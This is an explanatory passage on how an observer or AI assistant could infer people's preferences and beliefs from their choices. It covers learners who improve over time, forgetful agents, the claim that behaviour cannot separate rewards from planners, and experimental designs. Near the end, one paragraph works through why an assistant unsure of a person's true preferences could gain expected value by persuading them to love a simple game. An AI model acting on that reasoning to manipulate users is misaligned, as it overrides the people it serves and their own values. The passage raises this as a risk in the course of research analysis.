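Giving people less detail does not always mislead them, though. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, someone has to choose between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. If people are more likely to choose correctly when the difference in value is larger, as in the logit model, readers of the manual make more mistakes when the difference is only 1. With a standard amount of randomness, readers of the summary earn an average of 3.93 and readers of the manual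 3.86. An assistant that offers the summary first and links to the manual gets most of this small benefit while still letting people choose how much to learn.

### People who learn while the assistant watches

These calculations treat the person's values as fixed, and their beliefs as fixed between messages. But many people are still finding out what suits them. Someone new to a streaming service, for example, tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An assistant that takes the early choices as stable preferences will recommend the wrong things.

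In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study this situation, in which the learner acts, sees the reward and adjusts, while the observer sees only the actions. They prove what the observer can recover, which depends on how the learner learns.

One possibility is a *no-regret learner*. Regret is the total reward the learner would have earned by taking the best action every time, minus the total they actually earned. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of choices, so their average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. Suppose Liam tries several painkillers and gradually settles on one. An assistant that always recommends what he took last time will do nearly as well as he does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss exceeds his regret by at most 1, because its first recommendation is a blind guess. When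 the best choice depends on the situation, the assistant recommends what he last chose in the same situation and makes one blind guess per situation.

The assistant can't be sure of learning anything else about his preferences. Suppose Liam takes the same painkiller every day. It might be worth 1 to him and the alternative 0, or both might be worth 0.5, and he would have no regret in either case. However many days the assistant watches, any value it assigns to his usual painkiller will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. If the pharmacy runs out of Liam's usual painkiller, the assistant may not know what to suggest instead.

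More is possible if the learner continues to make mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' other learner follows the logit model and estimates the rewards more accurately over time. The observer then only has to count. If the learner chooses one option N₁ times and another N₂ times, the estimated difference in reward is

ln(N₁/N₂) / β,

where β measures how consistently the learner picks what seems best.

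Suppose β is 1 and one film genre is really worth 1.10 more to a viewer than another. For the first 20 evenings, the viewer thinks they are equally good and picks each half the time. The viewer then learns the difference and picks the better genre three times in four. After 100 evenings, the viewer has probably picked it about 70 times, which gives an estimate of ln(70/30) = 0.85. After 1,000 evenings, the count is about 745 and the estimate is 1.07, because the early choices make up a smaller share of the total.

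Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if the learner's average error does. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's grows only slightly faster. The guarantee is weak for options that the learner rarely picks, and the observer has to know β. The researchers conjecture that similar guarantees hold for other measures of error, such as how much someone would lose by acting on the estimates.

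A person who makes no mistakes reveals less than one who does, because mistakes show how close the alternatives are in value to that person. An observer can learn more about a careful person by changing the options. If Liam's usual painkiller were unavailable for a week, his choices would show which one he likes second best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open how much an observer could gain by intervening as well as watching.

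Both models also assume that the learner eventually learns to choose well. Hana wrongly thinks the gate is locked, so she walks around the hedge and takes 6 extra steps on every trip to the library. After 100 trips her regret is 600 steps and growing at the same rate, so neither guarantee applies to her. An assistant that copied her last route would take the long way every time, and to learn more it would have to tell her the gate is unlocked.

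### People who forget

Beliefs can also become less accurate over time. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who choose sensibly given what they remember, but whose memories fade. Someone looking for a lost phone may search several unlikely places because they have forgotten where they last used it.

In this model, a person stores a record of everything they have seen and done. At each step, parts of the record may change or disappear. The person then applies Bayes' rule to what is left and takes the action that looks best, allowing for how forgetful they are. Because losing a memory changes the record, the person's beliefs about the past can change even if nothing new happens.

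The researchers tested this on simulated people in a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom of the T shows which arm is correct, and the person earns more by reaching that arm quickly. At each step, each stored sighting of the object disappears with probability φ. (Zhu and colleagues write this as θ, but here θ is the human's reward parameter.) Simulated people with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the correct arm. Those with φ = 0.4 looked at the object for longer before leaving, and those with φ = 0.7 sometimes forgot on the way and went back to check. Those who forgot everything immediately didn't look at the object and picked an arm at random.

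An assistant can use such differences to estimate φ. It considers several values and, for each one, simulates many versions of what the person might still remember. After every move, it gives more weight to the versions in which that move was likely. Over 100 steps, the average error in φ fell to about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 90 percent of the improvement came within 45 steps. Some values, such as 0.4 and 0.6, were hard to tell apart at first because they often lead to the same moves.

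Zhu and colleagues then let an assistant that knew the correct arm do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen, or tell them what to do. Reminders carried a small penalty and direct advice a larger one. The assistant learned to do nothing for people with good memories. It gave moderately forgetful people more reminders and some direct advice, often just before they had to choose an arm. People who forgot almost immediately would have forgotten a reminder too, so it mostly told them which arm to choose.

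All these people were simulated, and the assistant knew how the maze worked, what form their forgetting took, and what goal they all shared. Knowing the goal matters for separating beliefs from values, because someone who returns to the room might have forgotten the object or might like being there. An assistant that is sure of the goal will attribute every return to forgetting.

A reminder could help an assistant tell whether a person's choice comes from what she believes or what she wants. Suppose Mara keeps going back to the kitchen, and the assistant thinks it equally likely that she can't remember turning off the stove or that she wants another biscuit. She would go back in either case, so watching her doesn't help the assistant tell which is true. The assistant now tells her, truthfully, that the stove is off. If she would still go back 20 percent of the time if she had forgotten, and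 80 percent of the time if she wants a biscuit, her next move will give the assistant about 0.28 bits of information, more than three times as much as the best question for patients A and B. The reminder also helps Mara if she had forgotten. But if she doubts the assistant and goes to check the stove herself, it will wrongly conclude that she wanted a biscuit.

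## Whether any set of experiments is enough

An assistant that misread Mara could show her a photo of the stove, move the biscuits to another room or ask what she remembers. Each experiment would rule out some explanations of her trips to the kitchen. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that even after running every possible experiment, an observer could not say what someone wants without making assumptions that no observation can supply.

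### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who knows a person's *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every situation. A situation can include everything that has happened so far, so the policy covers the person's response to every possible message, correction or change of task. The observer would learn nothing new from further experiments.

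The observer explains the policy with a reward function W and a *planner* G, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits if G(W) equals the policy. (Armstrong and Mindermann write R and p, but here those letters stand for the patient's ratio and belief.) A perfectly rational planner turns each reward function into the best policy for it, while a planner that models a human includes biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs.

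For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. Patient B, for example, accepts treatment when the chance of illness is above 20 percent, and all of these explanations fit:

| What B wants | How B decides |
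|---|---|
| The benefits of treatment, four times as much as to avoid its harms | Chooses the option with the highest expected utility |
| Nothing | Accepts above 20 percent and declines below it, regardless of what B wants |
| To accept above 20 percent and decline below it, for its own sake | Chooses whatever is most rewarding at that moment |
| The exact opposite of the first row | Chooses the option with the lowest expected utility |

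Amin and Singh proved that a well-chosen set of environments reveals the rewards of someone who acts optimally. The ambiguity here remains however many environments the observer tries, because the observer doesn't know how well the person plans.

Using probabilities does not avoid the problem. The probability of a policy, given a reward function, is

P(policy | W) = sum over planners of P(policy | W, G) × P(G).

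A planner either produces the policy or does not, so only P(G), the probability the observer gave each planner beforehand, can separate the planners that do. If the observer starts out a thousand times more confident in the first row of the table than in the last, the odds will still be a thousand to one after every experiment, because both rows predict the same results.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about two physical theories with identical predictions. The ambiguity is harmless there, because either theory can be used to make predictions. But an assistant acting for patient B would help B get treatment if it believed the first row and prevent treatment if it believed the last. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function that B's behaviour cannot rule out and under which the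 assistant's loss is at least half the largest possible.

### Showing Alice the other hand

In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. She loses only if Bob has four tens, which is unlikely given the cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and expect to win because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. Her belief and her values are both reversed in the second case, so she makes the same choice.

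If we show Alice that Bob's hand is weaker than hers and she still calls, that seems to show she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice we could learn what she wants by watching her when she knows Bob's hand, but they add that this works only because we already assume a great deal about people. She would also call if she wanted Bob to win but always did the opposite of what would achieve that.

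They call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as rational behaviour and which rewards are plausible. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are mistaken. An observer who could look inside Alice's brain would still need them. One part of her brain might estimate her chance of winning from the cards, but the observer would first have to know that this is what that part does.

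### Why simplicity does not pick the intended explanation

When several theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Applying a planner to a reward function to get the policy takes very little code, so no pair that fits the policy can be much shorter than the policy itself. The pairs in the second and third rows of the table are the policy with a few lines added, so they are close to the shortest possible. The pair in the last row is the first row's pair with two minus signs added, so those two are about equally long. These comparisons hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, although someone could invent a language in which the first row's pair was shortest.

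Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the intended explanation is longer than the policy. It has to specify how far each decision falls short of the best one, including, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The explanations in the second and third rows need no such detail, because they imply that B never makes a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky found that people gave different answers about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

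Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the second row, because a planner that ignores what B wants runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the second and third rows, but not a mixture that used the second in half of all situations and the third in the rest.

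### The chocolate auction

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives a smaller example. A person bids for chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. The seller calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour". Before each sale, the announcer mentions a random number. The person bids more for milk chocolate than for dark, and more after a high number than after a low one.

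The effect of the number may be an anchoring bias, or it may be a taste, if the person enjoys naming prices close to numbers they have just heard and is willing to pay for the pleasure. The higher bids for milk chocolate have three possible explanations. The person may prefer milk chocolate. They may prefer dark chocolate but be biased towards anything called "sweet" and against anything called "sour". Or they may prefer dark chocolate under neutral names but really enjoy any chocolate more when someone calls it sweet.

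Together these make six explanations that predict identical bids. If all six were equally likely, choosing one would take about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6) of information that the bids do not contain. This illustrates Armstrong's general argument that a person's preferences and biases together carry more information than their behaviour. An assistant that shops for this person would need the missing information to know which chocolate to buy and whether to shield them from random numbers. Survey researchers who subtract the effect of an irrelevant number from the effect of a forecast have already decided that anchoring is an error.

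Armstrong considers letting the person pick the number. Someone who enjoys naming nearby prices should pick a low number, so they can enjoy matching it with a lower bid. Someone who knows they have an anchoring bias should pick the amount they would have bid anyway, which cancels the bias. Someone who has the bias but doesn't know it might pick at random.

Suppose the person picks what they would have bid anyway. This looks like a bias, and an observer who still thinks it is a taste has to add another taste, such as a liking for naming the chocolate's true worth whenever someone asks for a number. Armstrong replies that this sounds contrived only because we assume that people want money, are fairly good at getting it, and either notice the bias and correct it or think the number doesn't matter. An observer without these assumptions might find an extra taste simpler than a full theory of human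 biases. Similarly, changing "sour" to "savoury" is a useful test only for someone who knows that "sour" puts people off.

Armstrong accepts that these assumptions are true of people, but thinks a machine cannot learn them just by watching. The experiment is still worth running because it rules out the original version of the taste explanation, and an observer who shares our assumptions has little reason to accept the revised version.

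### Whether simplicity might work after all

Some readers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper object that the same reasoning would prevent physicists from discovering laws of nature. A physicist explains events by combining laws with starting conditions, much as the observer explains choices by combining a planner with a reward function. In physics too, some silly pairs fit perfectly, such as a universe that starts out empty and laws that list every event that will ever happen. Physicists reject such theories, and a preference for simplicity seems to be a good reason to do so.

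If the shortest way to describe all events is to give the true laws and starting conditions, the silly theory is not the simplest, because its list of events would have to contain the true theory plus some extra code. The same could be true of people. If patient B's wants and ways of deciding produce B's behaviour, the shortest program for B's policy may be the intended explanation. The second row of the table would then contain that program plus an instruction to ignore what B wants, so a search for the shortest explanation would find the first row before the second.

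On this view, Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that the intended explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the policy, which is also the product of a very complicated brain. The explanation contains more information than the policy, but it doesn't have to be longer. For example, the instruction "write fifty nines" is shorter than the number it produces, even though it also contains the spelling of "nines".

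People seem to use simplicity to judge each other's motives. Suppose someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, and only when others are watching. Most of us would conclude that the person wants to look generous, even though we could also explain the behavior with a long list of biases.

One answer is that physicists could finish their work if they had unlimited data and computing power, but an observer who could predict everything a person does would still have to decide which actions were mistakes. A second answer builds on Armstrong and Mindermann's point about biases. The intended explanation produces a detailed account of someone's mistakes as well as their policy. Unless there is a short way to work out the mistakes from the policy, a program that produces both must be longer than one that produces only the policy. Nobody has found a short way, which is some evidence that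 none exists. The objectors respond that this assumes what it is meant to prove, because if the intended explanation is the shortest program for the policy, the account of mistakes adds no length.

The objectors are right that the conjecture remains unproven. But simplicity is enough only if the intended explanation is the shortest of all, shorter than the version with two minus signs and countless others that draw the line between tastes and mistakes slightly differently. When two explanations differ by only a few bits, which one is shorter can depend on the programming language. The shortest program for a human brain may also contain nothing we would recognise as a reward function or a planner.

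### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

If simplicity is not enough, an observer needs further assumptions. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic case for how many. In the optimistic case, programmers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the machine can then learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic case, a few labels are not enough, because some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. The machine reads a psychology paper and learns only that a human would write it. Armstrong thinks a more intelligent machine would do no better, because the categories themselves are not clearly separate.

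In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggests comparing people's actions with what they say they approve of. The same beliefs and preferences should influence both, so a difference between them is likely due to a bias. For example, people's choices are more impatient than their stated preferences. In the chocolate auction, we could tell the person that they bid more after high numbers and ask whether they are happy about it. Someone with a taste for matching numbers should say yes, while someone with a bias would probably want to change their bid.

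Martin accepts that this would reduce the need for labelled examples but not remove it. A difference between what people do and what they approve of shows that at least one is biased, but not which one, since people may approve of whatever sounds respectable. The comparison also misses any mistake that affects both. For example, Hana wrongly thinks the gate is locked, so she walks around the hedge and would approve of doing so.

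### Assuming a model and testing it

Economists usually start by assuming that people maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule and have stable tastes. Lu's theorem identifies beliefs and values only for people who fit such a model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of why economists accept these assumptions. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that economists could not learn from past sales what cutting it would do. They used a model to infer what car buyers want, and predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce pollution.

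Researchers can test whether these assumptions hold. Suppose a patient considers three cases with stated chances of illness of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the odds are 1/4, 1 and 4. If the patient believes the figures and has stable values, dividing R by the odds should give the same a/b each time. R values of 1, 4 and 16 pass the test because a/b is always 4, while values of 1, 3 and 9 fail because a/b falls from 4 to 3 to 2.25. Researchers cannot tell from this failure whether the patient doubted the figures, changed their values or does not maximise expected utility.

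A patient can also pass the test with beliefs and values that differ from the ones the adviser infers. A patient who always believes odds half as high as the stated ones, and whose a/b is 8, would also have an R of 1, 4 and 16. The adviser can detect this by asking what the patient believes, since the honest answers would be about 0.11, 0.33 and 0.67. No question could expose a patient who has the opposite values and always chooses the worst option by those values, because the patient would choose answers in the same way.

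An adviser can reasonably ignore the possibility that the patient wants nothing and just behaves in a certain way, because that explanation predicts nothing until someone has recorded the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the whole policy, but real researchers see a few choices and want to predict others. Once economists have fitted their model to the patient's response at 0.5, they can use it to predict the responses at 0.2 and 0.8. They therefore have good reason to prefer their model as long as it keeps passing tests, though passing doesn't show whether a stable habit such as anchoring is a mistake.

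### If beliefs and values are not separate

All these replies assume that people's beliefs and values are distinct. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), a post by the AI company Conjecture, disputes this. People often reject evidence that threatens their political values. The usual model treats this as noise in an otherwise rational process, and needs another correction for each new bias. Conjecture suggests that beliefs, values and ways of deciding are entangled, so that changing one can change the others. In its example, someone finds it hard to accept a colleague's criticism partly because the idea being criticised is their own. People can separate what they think is true from what they want, but this takes effort and may work only for one decision at a time.

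Even in the standard model, the line between beliefs and values depends on what we count as an outcome. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes Miriam, who chooses to be vaccinated. How much she wants the vaccine presumably depends on what she believes about the disease, but an algorithm might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. The patient's a also includes beliefs, about how bad the illness would be. So an adviser can separate p from a/b for one decision without having found values that are free of beliefs.

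Even if beliefs and values can't be separated, an information experiment still measures how a message changes choices. But it can't show how people would respond to a very different message, or whether they were making a mistake, because answering either question requires separating the two.

Researchers can check whether the separation holds well enough for a particular decision. They could tell half the patients the chance of illness and then the chance of side effects, and give the other half the same facts in reverse order. If each fact changes only the belief it is about, both groups should end with the same R. A lasting difference would suggest that the first fact had changed how patients responded to the second.

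The questions may also create the separation they are meant to measure. A patient asked to state a percentage and then weigh a cure against side effects may be distinguishing beliefs from values for the first time. The resulting a/b describes the patient after some reflection. An adviser may prefer this to a first reaction, but it could be a poor guide to patients who haven't been asked such questions.

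Entanglement also makes it hard to distinguish informing people from manipulating them. Someone who buys a product after seeing a persuasive advertisement may now want it, or may be acting against what they still want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant unsure which is true can have a reason to manipulate. Suppose it can either help someone spend their evenings as they like, which is worth 10, or persuade them to love a simple game, which is worth 9 by their original preferences and 40 by the new ones. Even if the assistant is 95 percent sure that the original preferences are the ones that count, the expected value of persuading them is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 40 = 10.55, which is more than the 10 from helping them.

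*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* takes the view that we attribute preferences to people to satisfy those preferences, not to predict what people will do. If so, where we draw the line between beliefs and values depends partly on which of someone's responses we decide an assistant should respect and which it should help to correct.

### What each design assumes

| Design | Main assumption | Whether researchers can test it |
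|---|---|---|
| Stating a probability | The person adopts the figure, and hearing it does not change their values | Partly, by asking for the belief again and comparing the change in R with the change in the odds |
| Asking for the belief | The person's stake in the outcome does not distort the answer | Not with ordinary bets, which can have the same distortion, but a proxy bet can help |
| Counting how often signals arrive | The person expects signals as often as they really arrive | Not from choices alone if utility depends on the state |
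| Betting on a proxy | The person has no stake in the proxy, accepts its overall probability and holds consistent beliefs | Partly, by checking that a second proxy gives the same belief |
| Random information treatment | The information affects choices only through the measured belief | Partly, by asking about related beliefs, measuring the wish to please and withdrawing the information |
| The same person before and after information | Tastes and unmeasured beliefs stay the same | Partly, by asking about other beliefs and having a group answer twice without information |
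| Giving employers more evidence | A worker's value to the employer rises in a straight line with productivity | Partly, by adding a third amount of evidence |
| Contingent menus | People foresee how they will distort news | Partly, by comparing their plans with their later choices |
| New environments, as in Amin and Singh or Villin and colleagues | The person understands each environment and acts optimally, or with a known amount of randomness | Partly, by setting paid tasks in the same environments |
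| Tasks with a known goal | The prize outweighs other wants, and beliefs are the same in other tasks | Partly, by raising the prize and adding tasks |
| Decisions near the threshold | The person and the observer both know the true risks | Mostly, by asking the person to estimate them |
| Comparing clips, as in Marklund and Van Roy | Raters add the reward they see to the reward they expect later, and their expectations do not change between clips | Partly, by checking whether one reward function and one set of expectations fit all the verdicts |
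| Rating after the outcome | Ratings change because the outcome corrected a prediction | Partly, by asking for the prediction first |
| Questions chosen by an assistant | The assistant has considered someone like this person and knows how randomly they choose | Partly, by repeating questions and checking its predictions |
| Watching someone learn, as in Abdel Sadek and colleagues | The person eventually learns to choose well | Partly, by pointing out an option they have overlooked |
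| All of the above | People generally try to get what they want | No |
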